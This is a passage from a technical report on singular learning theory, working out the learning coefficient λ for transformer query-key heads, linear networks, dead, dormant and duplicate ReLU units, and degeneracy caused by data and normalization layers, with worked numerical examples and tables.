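Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, calculate λ exactly for a query-key block of any size. Their model is a graph transformer, where the tokens are the nodes of a graph and each node attends to the nodes visible to it. They freeze the encoder that turns nodes into vectors and train only the query and key matrices of one head. This student head learns to reproduce the attention probabilities of a teacher head with known matrices, so a perfect solution exists.

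As before, E is the number of components in each vector and D is the width of the head. Let A and B be the transposes of the query and key matrices, so that both have E rows and D columns. The scores depend on A and B only through the product C = ABᵀ. The teacher's product C\* has rank r, so the teacher compares tokens along r independent pairs of query and key directions. The student can use up to D such pairs, so if r is smaller than D, D − r of them are spare.

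Varadarajan and colleagues first replace the attention loss with the squared distance between ABᵀ and C\*, summed over all entries. This leaves λ unchanged if every small change in C also changes the attention probabilities, because the loss then lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance. They assume this explicitly and warn that one must check it for the particular graphs and encoder, since the architecture does not guarantee it. If the encoder's vectors do not vary along some direction, the assumption fails and λ can be lower than their formula gives.

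### Regular, flat and higher-order directions

In suitable coordinates, C\* has r positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the solution that Varadarajan and colleagues call canonical, A and B both hold the square roots of these numbers in their first r columns, and the D − r spare columns are zero. With E = 8, D = 4 and r = 2, the block has 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 weights and a nominal value of 32. Small changes to the weights fall into three groups.

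The first two rows and first two columns of C together have 28 entries. Each entry changes in direct proportion to some change in the weights, so the loss rises quadratically along 28 regular directions. In general, there are r(2E − r) regular directions.

The symmetry group consists of all invertible 4-by-4 matrices and has 16 dimensions. The matrices that only mix the two spare columns with each other have no effect, because those columns are zero. They form the stabilizer, which has 2 × 2 = 4 dimensions, so the orbit has 16 − 4 = 12 dimensions, giving 12 flat directions. In general, with D columns of which D − r are spare, the orbit has D² − (D − r)² = r(2D − r) dimensions.

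The remaining 64 − 28 − 12 = 24 directions are higher-order. They correspond to the entries of the spare columns in the six rows that the teacher doesn't use. The query entries form a 6-by-2 matrix V and the key entries form a 2-by-6 matrix S, and they affect the loss only through the product VS. Changing V or S alone doesn't affect the loss. Changing both can raise it, and the loss then rises as the fourth power of the size of the change. In general, there are 2(E − r)(D − r) such directions.

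Some of the regular directions also affect the remaining 36 entries of C. Varadarajan and colleagues subtract that influence, and what is left is zero exactly when C has rank r. Up to constant factors, the loss near the canonical solution is then

|u|² + |VS|²

where u stands for the 28 regular coordinates. The set where VS is zero is not a single orbit of the symmetry group. Murfet told Filan that "symmetry" is not a sufficient concept for this kind of freedom, where you can move in one way or in another but not in both at once, and that he would call it degeneracy instead.

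### The exact value of λ

The regular part adds 28/2 = 14 to λ, and the flat part adds nothing. The remaining part, |VS|², is the squared size of a matrix product. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) prove in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that λ for such a function is half the codimension of the set where the product is zero. The codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set's largest piece.

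We can find that dimension by counting degrees of freedom. If V has rank p, it has p(8 − p) of them. Each of the six columns of S must lie in the (2 − p)-dimensional space that V sends to zero, which adds 6(2 − p). The total is 12 for p = 0, 13 for p = 1 and 12 for p = 2. The largest piece therefore has 13 dimensions, so the codimension is 24 − 13 = 11 and the higher-order directions add 5.5 to λ. For the whole block, λ is 14 + 5.5 = 19.5.

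The general formula, which Varadarajan and colleagues prove, is

λ = r(2E − r)/2 + [(E − r)(D − r) − ⌊(D − r)²/4⌋]/2

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The multiplicity is 1 if D − r is even and 2 if it is odd, when two values of p tie for the largest piece. With E = 8 and D = 4, the formula gives the following values.

| Teacher rank r | Regular directions | Flat directions | Higher-order directions | Half the Hessian rank | λ |
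|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 16 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 39 | 15 | 10 | 19.5 | 22 |
| 2 | 28 | 12 | 24 | 14 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 7 | 42 | 7.5 | 17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 14 |

At full rank, subtracting the 16 symmetry dimensions from the 64 weights gives the right answer, (64 − 16)/2 = 24. At r = 2, the same calculation gives an answer that is too high by 4.5. Replacing 16 with the true orbit dimension of 12 gives (64 − 12)/2 = 26, which is further off. Both calculations would be right at r = 2 only if the loss rose quadratically in every direction that the symmetry doesn't make flat.

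Half the Hessian rank underestimates λ, giving 14, because the Hessian can't distinguish the 24 higher-order directions from flat ones. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that half the Hessian rank never exceeds λ at a local minimum if power series can express the loss. The upper limit of 26 can also be tightened. As in the bound that Graziani uses for solutions where the Jacobian loses rank, each direction with no first-order effect can add at most 1/4, so λ is at most 14 + 24/4 = 20. The actual value is 19.5.

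### The Aoyagi–Watanabe formula

The part of the formula for |VS|² is a special case of a result by Aoyagi and Watanabe from 2005. They studied reduced-rank regression, in which a linear network predicts N outputs from M inputs through H hidden units, and the true linear map has rank r. If N + r ≤ M + H, M + r ≤ N + H and H + r ≤ M + N, then the smallest λ among all solutions is

λ = [2(H + r)(M + N) + 2MN − (H + r)² − M² − N²]/8

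plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd. For M = N = 8, H = 4 and r = 2, this is (192 + 128 − 36 − 64 − 64)/8 = 19.5, as before.

If one of the conditions fails, a simpler expression replaces this one. For example, if M + H < N + r, then λ = [HM + r(N − H)]/2. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) uses a case of this kind, with M = 3, N = 4, H = 3 and r = 3, and estimates λ as 6.329, where the exact value is 6. This case doesn't test the higher-order term, because the hidden layer has no spare units. The network has 21 weights and a 9-dimensional symmetry group, and (21 − 9)/2 is already 6.

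A larger experiment has the same limitation. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports LLC estimates for factorizations of 100-by-100 matrices, at 20 values of the network's rank r from 1 to 100. The estimates follow a quadratic curve that peaks at rank 100, as does r(200 − r)/2, the formula's first term for a network whose width equals its rank.

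Using the formula on a real problem also requires the true rank, which is usually unknown. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that this is circular for statisticians who want to choose a rank by penalizing complexity, because the penalty depends on λ, and λ depends on the rank they are trying to find.

### Solutions with the same product and a different λ

Varadarajan and colleagues prove their theorem for one canonical solution. It extends to every solution that the symmetry can reach from there, since the symmetry changes neither the loss nor the volumes. It does not cover solutions with the same product C\* whose spare columns are not zero. The theorem assumes a frozen encoder and does not involve the value and output matrices. The paper contains no experiment, but they propose running samplers to check the formula. They leave a full transformer to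 future work.

Muta and Imaizumi fill part of this gap. They calculate λ at three solutions of the same reduced-rank regression problem, and their results apply to the query-key block because both problems reduce to the same squared distance. In our example, their formula gives λ = 20 when the two spare query columns are non-zero and independent of the used ones, while the two spare key columns are still zero. The result is also 20 if the queries and keys swap roles, and 19.5 at the canonical solution.

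At the solutions with λ = 20, the stabilizer is trivial, because only the identity matrix leaves four independent columns unchanged. The orbit therefore has its full 16 dimensions, but λ is 4 below the baseline of 24. The spare query columns have 16 entries, which can all change freely because the matching key columns are zero. The symmetry accounts for 8 of these free directions, and the other 8 exist only because the teacher has low rank. So a solution can have an orbit of full dimension and still have λ below the baseline.

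The gap in λ between solutions grows when the input and output sizes differ. One of Muta and Imaizumi's examples has 3 inputs, 10 outputs, 2 hidden units and a true map of rank 1, so one hidden unit is enough. If the spare unit has zero incoming weights and non-zero outgoing weights, λ = 7. If it has non-zero incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, λ = 10.5. The fit holds 3 incoming weights at zero in the first case and 10 outgoing weights at zero in the second, so the values of λ differ by (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5. Both networks compute the same linear map with zero loss. Other things being equal, a Bayesian learner's odds in favour of the solution with λ = 7 grow as n^3.5, where n is the number of training examples. At a million examples, this factor is 10²¹.

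The researchers also computed the Hessian eigenvalues in this example. At the solution where the spare unit has no weights at all, λ is again 7, but the formula for regular directions gives a Hessian rank of only 12, half of which is 6.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) covers deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. It lists the freedom to insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers as a global degeneracy, present throughout weight space, and low rank as a local one. When all layers have the same width, a solution's λ depends only on the ranks of the individual matrices and of the products of neighbouring ones. λ is smallest where every matrix has the same rank as the target map, which is the counterpart of the canonical solution.

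Weight decay is a reason to expect trained networks near such solutions. Non-zero spare columns increase the norm of the weights without improving the fit, so weight decay pushes them toward zero. Without weight decay, the canonical solution has the same loss as the others, and there is no particular reason for a network that starts from random weights to end there.

### When do generic symmetries cancel in a comparison?

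The degeneracy from generic symmetries cancels between two networks of the same architecture if the symmetry orbits have their full dimension in both, as they do at typical weight settings. Two copies of a transformer meet this condition if their query, key, value and output matrices all have full rank and they have no idle or duplicate units.

For the polynomial networks that Graziani's theorem covers, λ equals the baseline if every solution is good. No comparable theorem covers trained transformers.

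The cancellation fails in several common comparisons:

- **Different ranks.** Take two heads with E = 8 and D = 4, one with a product of rank 4 and the other at the canonical solution for rank 2. Their orbits have 16 and 12 dimensions. From the orbits alone, you would expect the second head to have a λ that is higher by 2, but it is lower by 4.5. For a head the size of those in GPT-2 small (E = 768, D = 64), the formula gives 47,104 at full rank and 35,712 at rank 32.
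- **Different widths.** A head of width 4 that learns a teacher of rank 4 has λ = 24. A head of width 6 that learns the same teacher has λ = 27.5, although both compute the same scores. Subtracting the full symmetry dimension would give 30 for the wider head.
- **Different numbers of heads.** An attention layer with 768-component vectors has 2,359,296 weights, whether it has 12 heads of width 64 or 6 heads of width 128. The symmetries give it 98,304 flat directions in the first case and 196,608 in the second, so the baselines differ by 49,152.
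- **Different activations.** A ReLU network and a GELU network of the same shape have different baselines, because only the ReLU units have rescaling directions.

In practice, a trained matrix usually has its maximum possible rank, because it has small numbers instead of exact zeros. If the third diagonal entry of C\* is 0.001, the exact rank is 3 and λ is 22. But setting this entry to zero adds a squared error of only 10⁻⁶, so a Bayesian learner needs about a million examples, up to constant factors, to detect it. With far fewer examples, the head behaves as if it had rank 2. Whether the symmetries of two networks cancel can therefore depend on the tolerance you use to compare them.

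### Is low rank unused capacity or learned structure?

The head of width 4 and rank 2 has both. Its rank is a fact about what it has learned, since it compares tokens in two independent ways and not four. Its spare columns are capacity that the task doesn't need. λ combines the two, and we can see how by keeping the learned function fixed while changing the width:

| Head width D, with E = 8 and r = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
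|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 14 | 17 | 19.5 | 24 | 27.5 |

All five heads compute the same scores. The value of 14 at D = 2 comes from specifying the learned map, and anything above 14 comes from keeping the spare columns from interfering. So λ doesn't determine the rank unless the width is also known. For example, a λ of 24 could come from a head of width 4 that makes four comparisons or a head of width 6 that makes only two.

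At a fixed width, the results are more favourable to the correspondence claim. Among canonical solutions with D = 4, λ falls from 24 to 14 as the rank falls from 4 to 0, and the head makes one fewer comparison each time the rank drops by one. This drop in λ is learned degeneracy in this report's sense, because the learned function causes it. But its size still depends on the architecture. Going from rank 4 to rank 2 lowers λ by 4.5 at width 4 and by 3.5 at width 6.

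Weight decay can lower λ with or without changing what the head computes. If it removes a weak third comparison, the head's scores change and λ falls from 22 to 19.5. If it only shrinks the idle weights in the spare query columns to zero, λ falls from 20 to 19.5 and every score stays the same.

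## How much degeneracy do dead, dormant and redundant units add?

The baseline of 150 for the network with 320 parameters assumes that all 20 hidden units do useful work. Each unit has 16 parameters: 10 incoming weights, a bias and 5 outgoing weights. One of the 16 directions only rescales the unit and adds nothing to λ. The other 15 add 1/2 each, so a working unit contributes 7.5. An idle or redundant unit contributes less, by an amount that depends on whether it is dead, responds to the data but has outgoing weights of zero, or repeats what another unit computes. A dormant unit can look similar to these, but it normally still contributes the full 7.5.

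### Dead units and units with zero outgoing weights

Suppose a ReLU unit's input sum (its weighted inputs plus its bias) is clearly negative on every input in the data distribution. Small changes to the incoming weights leave it negative, and the outgoing weights multiply zero. The loss is therefore exactly flat in all 16 parameters, and the unit contributes nothing to λ.

Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, shows that to be deleted without changing λ, a dead unit must output zero on every input at all weight settings in a neighbourhood of the solution. In Aoyagi's example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are never negative, and a unit with input sum −x₁ − x₂ − 1 stays dead if its two weights and its bias each change by less than 1. For the remaining units, Aoyagi writes λ as a sum over groups of units and applies the formula for a linear network to each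 group, with the bias as one more input. For a single working unit with 5 outputs and 11 inputs, this gives (5 + 11 − 1)/2 = 7.5, in agreement with the count above.

If four of the 20 units are dead, λ is 16 × 7.5 = 120, the same as the baseline for a network with only 16 hidden units. If all 20 units work, λ is 150. At a million training examples, this difference of 30 adds about 414 to the log posterior odds in favor of the network with dead units. The network with 20 working units would need a loss about 0.0004 lower per example to make up for it.

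A ReLU unit with a non-zero incoming weight can be exactly dead only if its inputs are bounded. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, every such unit switches on for some of them. A unit whose average input sum is six standard deviations below zero switches on for about one input in a billion. Strictly, it contributes 7.5 to λ, but a Bayesian learner with a million examples could not distinguish it from a dead unit.

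A live unit with zero outgoing weights contributes v · ReLU(w·x) to the network's output, with v = 0. The loss rises quadratically in each of the 5 components of v, while the 11 incoming parameters in w can change freely as long as v stays at zero. The unit therefore adds 5/2 = 2.5 to λ, provided that small changes to the other units can't reproduce its response. Four such units and 16 working ones give λ = 130, which is 10 higher than for the network with four dead units, although both networks compute the same function.

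The two cases also differ during training. The gradient for an outgoing weight is the error at that output times the unit's activity, averaged over the data. A live unit with zero outgoing weights therefore receives a gradient on those weights whenever its activity could help reduce the error, so training can make use of the unit. A dead unit receives no gradient on any of its 16 parameters.

A ReLU unit whose 16 parameters are all zero is a borderline case. If the inputs are bounded, settings with a bias negative enough to make the unit dead fill a fixed share of every small ball around this point. The volume of low-loss settings therefore does not shrink to zero with the tolerance, and the unit contributes 0. A unit with a smooth activation such as swish has no such region of dead settings, and with all its weights at zero it contributes up to 2.5 in a network of this shape.

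### An idle unit with a polynomial activation

Graziani shows in a very small network how much the contribution of an idle unit can depend on the activation. The network has one input, one output and one hidden unit with activation z^r, where r is a whole number of at least 2. With incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, it computes

f(x) = b · a^r · x^r

If the target is u·x^r, the loss is (b·a^r − u)², up to a constant factor. For any nonzero u, λ is 1/2, as in the ReLU example with the loss (vw − 6)².

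For u = 0, the target is the zero function and the loss is b²a^(2r), which is zero when b = 0 or a = 0. Near a point where b = 0 and a is not zero, the loss behaves like b², so the local λ is 1/2. Near a point where a = 0 and b is not zero, it behaves like a^(2r), so the local λ is 1/(2r). The global λ is therefore 1/(2r), which is 1/4 for r = 2, 1/6 for r = 3 and 1/20 for r = 10.

The hidden unit does nothing in any of these networks. The difference between 1/4 and 1/20 comes from the programmer's choice of activation, so it cannot reflect a difference between learned algorithms. Even with r fixed, λ depends on whether the incoming or the outgoing weight is zero.

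### Duplicate units

Now suppose two live ReLU units in the 320-parameter network have the same incoming weights w and the outgoing weights v₁ and v₂. Together they contribute (v₁ + v₂) · ReLU(w·x). You can add any vector of five numbers to v₁ and subtract it from v₂ without changing the function, so this split adds 5 flat directions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists such pairs among the internal redundancies of networks and notes that the division between the two units is unidentifiable. For ReLU, the incoming weights need only be positive multiples of each other, because rescaling makes up the difference.

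The pair has 32 parameters and 7 flat directions, 5 from the split and 2 from rescaling, so it contributes at most 25/2 = 12.5 to λ, compared with 15 for two distinct working units. The contribution is exactly 12.5 if v₁ and v₂ are not proportional to each other and the other units compute different features. If v₁ and v₂ are proportional, for example when each unit carries half of the output, λ is lower still, because the two sets of incoming weights can move in opposite directions with effects that cancel to first order.

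Two ReLU units with opposite incoming weights, w and −w, can together produce a purely linear term, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. One such pair alone adds no flat direction. But if the network also has a unit that is on for every input, that unit can produce linear terms too. Part of a linear term can then be shifted between the pair and the third unit without changing the network's output, which gives one more flat direction.

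### The embedding principle

Splitting a unit in two also builds a wider network from a narrower one. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove the embedding principle for fully connected networks. This principle states that a network's loss landscape contains all the critical points of every narrower network of the same depth. Critical points are the weight settings where the gradient of the loss is zero, and they include minima and saddle points.

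At a critical point of the narrow network, one hidden unit can be replaced by two copies without changing the function. Both copies keep the original incoming weights, and one gets a share α of each outgoing weight while the other gets 1 − α. The gradient for each outgoing weight is still zero, because the copies have the same activity as the original. The gradient for a copy's incoming weights is the original gradient times the copy's share, so it is also zero. The wider network is therefore at a critical point for every value of α. Adding K units in this way gives at least K flat directions, unless all units of the narrow network have zero outgoing weights.

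With five outputs, the two copies can split each output weight in a different proportion, which gives a duplicate pair its 5 flat directions. Splitting the weights this way leaves the function and the loss unchanged, but the gradient stays zero only under further conditions, such as a perfect fit. Otherwise, the errors at different outputs no longer cancel in the gradient of a copy's incoming weights.

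Zhang and colleagues checked the effect on the Hessian by training networks of width 2 to a critical point and splitting one unit. Each added unit produced one more zero eigenvalue. On a one-dimensional fitting problem, the number of clearly negative eigenvalues also grew, from 0 at width 2 to 1 at width 3 and 2 at width 4, so a minimum of the narrow network had become a saddle point of the wider ones. *Embedding Principle* (2021), the longer version of the work, shows that the embedded critical points form high-dimensional surfaces, which are in general curved if the network has three or more layers.

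Zhang and colleagues also found signs of embedding in an ordinary training run. They trained a ReLU network of width 400 on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, starting from small weights, until the loss had almost stopped falling. Apart from units with very small weights, the units fell into 58 groups with nearly parallel incoming weights. They kept one unit from each group, gave it the group's combined output and trained the reduced network briefly. Its loss levelled off at the same value, and it agreed with the original on about 98.5 per cent of 10,000 test images. Most of the 400 units were therefore redundant at that point in training. However, the units in each group were only approximate duplicates, and exact flat directions require exact duplicates.

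### Bounds for networks with spare units

A network with spare units can compute the same function with many different weights, and each choice has its own λ. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. The bounds cover solutions where all weights of the spare units are zero and, for networks with a single input, solutions where the spare units have the same incoming weight as a working unit and zero outgoing weights.

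Kurumadani explains the bounds as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of incoming weights on the spare units. Each item is an independent way the spare units can change the function, and its price is the number of incoming weights multiplied together in the corresponding power-series term. The number of items cannot exceed the number of outgoing weights on the spare units. The spare units' contribution to λ is then at most half the number of items you can buy, counting fractions of an item.

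For example, a swish network might have 10 inputs, 5 outputs, 20 hidden units and no biases, but need only 16 of the hidden units. The 16 working units have 15 weights each and no rescaling symmetry, so they contribute 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 to the learning coefficient. The four spare units have 40 incoming and 20 outgoing weights. The smallest items have size 1 and there are 50 of them, so the limit on total size allows the maximum of 20 items, and the spare units contribute at most 10. The total is therefore at most 130, which matches the ReLU network with four live units whose outgoing weights are zero.

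Spare units can add much less to the learning coefficient λ when the network has few inputs and outputs. For example, a tanh network with one input and one output might need only two of its six hidden units. If the four spare units copy a working unit's incoming weight, that unit can absorb their simplest effects by adjusting its own weights. The remaining effects have sizes 2, 3, 4 and so on, and four spare units can cover a total size of 4, which is all of the first effect and two-thirds of the second. Each fully covered effect adds 1/2 to λ, so the four units together add 5/6. They would add 1/2 each if they had unrelated incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The two working units add 2, so λ ≈ 2.83, compared with a nominal value of 6. Kurumadani's bound agrees here with an exact result that Aoyagi had published for tanh networks with one input.

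The bound is sometimes looser. For a linear network with 8 inputs, 8 hidden units and 8 outputs that learns the zero function, the bound is 32 and the true value is 24.

### Dormant units

Unit activity in real networks is rarely exactly zero, so a useful definition of dormant units has to allow for some activity. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on controlling groups of drones, uses a standard definition that counts a unit as dormant if its average absolute activity over the data, divided by the average for its layer, is below a chosen threshold τ. A dead unit has a ratio of zero and is always dormant, but most choices of τ also include units that are still active.

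A dormant unit that isn't dead has one exactly flat direction, from rescaling, and any others are only nearly flat. It contributes the full 7.5 to λ, because λ describes the limit of zero tolerance. With a finite number of examples it can look degenerate, but the ratio of its activity to the layer average is a poor guide to how degenerate it looks. Suppose an average unit in the layer has an activity of 1 and all outgoing weight vectors have length 1. One dormant unit outputs 1 on 1 per cent of inputs and zero on the rest, and another outputs about 0.01 on every input. Both have a ratio of 0.01, but deleting the first raises the squared error by about 0.01 and deleting the second raises it by about 0.0001. A Bayesian learner would detect the first increase after about 100 examples and the second after about 10,000.

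The ratio also changes when a unit's weights are rescaled, although a dead unit stays dead under any rescaling. If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 0.001 and its outgoing weights by 1,000, the function and λ stay the same, but the unit becomes dormant at any usual threshold.

| State of an extra unit | Flat directions, out of 16 | Added to λ | λ with 16 working units and four extra ones |
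|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 16 | 0 | 120 |
| Live, with zero outgoing weights | 11 | 2.5 | 130 |
| Duplicate of a working unit | 6 | 5 (less if the outgoing weights are proportional) | 140 |
| Dormant but not dead | 1 | 7.5 | 150 |

The networks in the first three rows can compute exactly the same function with the same 16 features. But other things being equal, a Bayesian learner's odds in favour of four dead units over four duplicates grow as n²⁰. So λ can vary by 20 in this small network even though the working algorithm is the same.

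He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a unit silent only if both its output and its gradient are zero, because a unit with zero output may still be learning. This distinction matters for activations such as tanh, but not for ReLU, where a unit that outputs zero on every input also has zero gradients. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, in a network with residual paths and layer normalization, an activity threshold missed units that had lost their ability to learn.

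### Why units die

Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, links unit death to two quantities measurable before training. The experiments mostly use agents that learn Atari games. The encoder, a stack of layers with fixed random weights, turns each screen into 3,136 numbers, which feed a trained layer of 64 ReLU units.

The number of units that are dead from the start depends partly on the offset, which is the distance of the average input from zero divided by the spread of the inputs. Each ReLU unit is on for inputs on one side of a boundary and off for the rest. If the inputs form a tight cluster far from zero, a randomly placed boundary usually misses the cluster, so the unit is either on for all inputs or off for all of them, and in the second case it is dead. Pong has a large offset because its background is bright and mostly unchanging.

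Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen and trained six agents with the same encoders as before. The offset fell from 23–33 to about 0.7, and the number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63. This evidence is limited because each encoder had one run per setting and the subtraction also changed the overall size of the inputs.

The effect also appears outside games. Norton trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of GPT-2 small, moving the activations further from zero while keeping their overall size fixed. The share of units that output zero on 400,000 test tokens was 0.2% at the normal offset, 22.8% at twice the offset, 83.7% at four times and 99.1% at eight times. At the two largest offsets, most of these units were alive at the start and died within the first 50 training steps.

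The other quantity is the learning rate multiplied by the fan-in, the number of inputs a unit has. The optimizer Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate in one step. If all the changes push the input sum in the same direction, it moves by about the learning rate times the fan-in. With Norton's learning rate of 0.00025 and inputs of size 1, that is about 0.78 for a unit with 3,136 inputs and 0.016 for one with 64. In the game Breakout, the layer with 3,136 inputs per unit lost a median of 75 per cent of its units, and the next layer, with 64, lost 27 per cent. Norton considers this evidence weaker than the evidence for the offset. The same order would appear if earlier layers accumulated more negative weights, and the order reverses under the strictest rules for counting a unit as alive.

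Changing targets also kill units. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys the evidence that networks lose the ability to learn when their data keep changing, as routinely happens in reinforcement learning because an agent's behaviour determines what it sees next. In an experiment by He and Liu, agents learned to choose the quality of streamed video while the bandwidth switched between low and high. The share of units with zero output kept rising, and nearly all of those units stayed at zero. A dead unit receives no gradient and has little chance of recovering, so each change of conditions can add to the total.

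*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in large dense networks, the share of dormant units rises late in training in the part that estimates future reward. Weight decay doesn't cause these units to die, but *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that it shrinks the weights of units without a gradient, because no gradient opposes the decay. As long as the bias shrinks at the same rate as the weights, the input sum keeps its sign and the unit stays dead.

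### Does the number of dead units say anything about the algorithm?

In an earlier study, Norton took the number of live units as a measure of a game's complexity. Norton withdrew that conclusion after the Pong experiment, because the same game with the same encoders could end with 3 live units or 63. Each unit of that layer has 3,136 incoming weights, a bias and 64 outgoing weights, so a live unit can add up to half that total, about 1,600, to λ. Going from 6 live units to 59 could therefore raise λ by as much as 84,800. The true increase is probably much smaller, because the screens do not vary in 3,136 independent ways, but it would still come from subtracting an average image, which has no obvious connection with the complexity of the game.

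The task has some influence on the number of live units. In image classifiers, Norton made the classes harder to separate while keeping the pictures, the encoder and the starting weights the same, and the harder version ended with fewer live units in all 15 pairs. In a network with a different kind of output layer, going from 2 to 32 classes raised the median number of live units from 10 to 50. The live-unit count is not a reliable measure of difficulty or of the number of classes, because it fell with one and rose with the other in different set-ups.

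The count also depends on the data used to measure it. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) describes a network trained to classify images as the number of classes grew from 5 to 100. The number of dead units fell, partly because a larger and more varied test set was more likely to contain an image that switched a given unit on. The counting rule matters too. Norton's Pong agents had 59 to 63 live units when a unit counted as live if it was on for at least 1 per cent of screens, but only 38 to 53 when its average output had to exceed 0.01.

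The fraction of dead units in a network is related to how well it can keep learning. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) found a correlation of −0.51 between this fraction and the final average accuracy on a sequence of tasks, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Networks with less than about 8 per cent dead units reached 27 to 33 per cent accuracy, and those with more than 25 per cent dead units reached 20 per cent or less. Keeping units alive does not guarantee better learning. When Norton divided the learning rate of the first trained layer by 49, more units survived in Breakout but the agents scored lower, although the lower learning rate may itself have slowed their learning.

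The number of live units does limit which algorithms are possible. One Pong agent in Norton's earlier study had three live units in its first trained layer and finished with a score of +18.8 out of a possible +21. All the information it used from the screen had to pass through those three numbers, which rules out any algorithm that needs more. The count isn't enough to determine what the three numbers represent or how the later layers combine them into a move.

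## How much degeneracy comes from the data?

The learning coefficient (λ) depends on the data as well as the network. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, defines it for a statistical model, the true distribution of the data and a prior over the weights, though the prior normally has no influence.

For example, the baseline of 150 for the network with 320 parameters assumes that its 10 inputs are linearly independent. If the ninth input is always the sum of the first two and the tenth always equals the third, the inputs span only 8 dimensions. Each of the 20 hidden units then has two combinations of incoming weights that never affect its output, which adds 40 flat directions and lowers λ to 130. The network with four live units whose outgoing weights are zero also has λ = 130, but here all 20 units are working.

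### Inputs that span fewer dimensions

In *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, Chun (2026) proves the general rule for a single linear layer. The layer multiplies an input x with d components by an m × d weight matrix W and learns to copy a teacher matrix W\*. The loss is the average of |(W − W\*)x|² over the data.

Let u be one row of W − W\*. It contributes the average of (u·x)² to the loss. This is zero exactly when u is orthogonal to every input, and otherwise it grows quadratically with the size of u. If the inputs span d_s dimensions, each row has d − d_s flat directions and d_s directions in which the loss rises quadratically. Adding up the m rows gives

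λ = m·d_s/2

which is m(d − d_s)/2 lower than the nominal value md/2.

The smallest example has one output and inputs of the form (t, 2t). The output is (w₁ + 2w₂)t, so you can add 2 to w₁ and subtract 1 from w₂ without changing it. This makes λ 1/2 instead of 1.

The degeneracy from the data depends on the span of the inputs, which can have more dimensions than the surface they lie on. A circle around the origin is a one-dimensional curve, but its points span a plane. If the inputs lie on such a circle in a 12-dimensional space, they span two of the 12 dimensions, so a matrix applied to them has λ = m, compared with a nominal value of 6m.

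The rule also lowers the earlier limit of about 1,600 on what a live unit can add to λ in Norton's Pong agents. If the unit's 3,136 inputs spanned only 500 dimensions, the limit would be about 280.

Chun's proof covers one linear layer with squared loss. For deep networks, Chun only conjectures that each layer's λ falls by the same amount when all other weights are frozen. Deep networks do have the same flat directions, because a change to a weight matrix that doesn't alter its output for any vector that reaches it leaves everything downstream the same. In a network with p weights, λ is therefore at most (p − m(d − d_s))/2.

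In a hidden layer, however, the span of the inputs depends on the earlier weights. If the earlier layers compress their input into a few dimensions, the network may have learned this compression, and the resulting degeneracy is not due to the data alone.

### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and softmax

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean from a vector's d components, so they sum to zero and the vectors lie in a subspace with d − 1 dimensions. You can therefore add the same number to all d weights in any row of the next weight matrix without changing the output. If the matrix has m rows, this gives m flat directions and lowers λ by m/2.

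LayerNorm's division by the spread does not affect the count, because rescaling vectors does not change which dimensions they span. For the same reason, RMSNorm, which divides without subtracting the mean, removes no dimensions. Its outputs lie on a sphere around the origin, but that sphere spans all d dimensions. If the vectors spanned fewer than d dimensions before RMSNorm, they span the same ones afterwards.

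This degeneracy is in the matrix that multiplies the normalized vector, whereas scale invariance concerns the weights that produce the vector. It is also exact, because the components sum to zero regardless of the small constant in the denominator.

Softmax outputs are positive numbers that sum to 1. They also lie on a plane with d − 1 dimensions, but this plane does not pass through the origin, so the outputs span all d dimensions and create no flat directions in a layer without a bias. If the layer has a bias vector b, you can take any vector c of m numbers, add cᵢ to every weight in row i, and subtract cᵢ from the i-th bias. Because the inputs sum to 1, the weight change adds cᵢ to the i-th output, and the bias change cancels it. This again gives m flat directions and lowers λ by m/2.

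The softmax case also covers LayerNorm as real models use it, with a learned gain and shift for each component. If component i has gain gᵢ and shift sᵢ, the outputs y satisfy

Σ yᵢ/gᵢ = Σ sᵢ/gᵢ

This surface generally does not pass through the origin, so the m flat directions exist only if the next layer has a bias. GPT-2 small has these biases. In each of its 12 blocks, the query, key and value matrices each produce 768 numbers from one normalized vector, and the first matrix of the feed-forward layer produces 3,072 from another. That makes 5,376 flat directions per block and 64,512 in the whole model. They lower the baseline by 32,256, about a twentieth as much as the attention symmetries do.

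The effect cancels between two trained copies of GPT-2 small, but not between a model with LayerNorm and one with RMSNorm.

### How well do LLC estimates match the theorem?

Chun tested the predictions on single linear layers trained to copy a teacher layer of the same shape. Each layer trained on 2,000 examples until its loss was below 0.0001. Chun then estimated the LLC with a sampler that takes noisy gradient steps around the solution. The drops below are differences between two estimates, one with unrestricted Gaussian inputs and one with restricted inputs. Chun reports medians over five random seeds.

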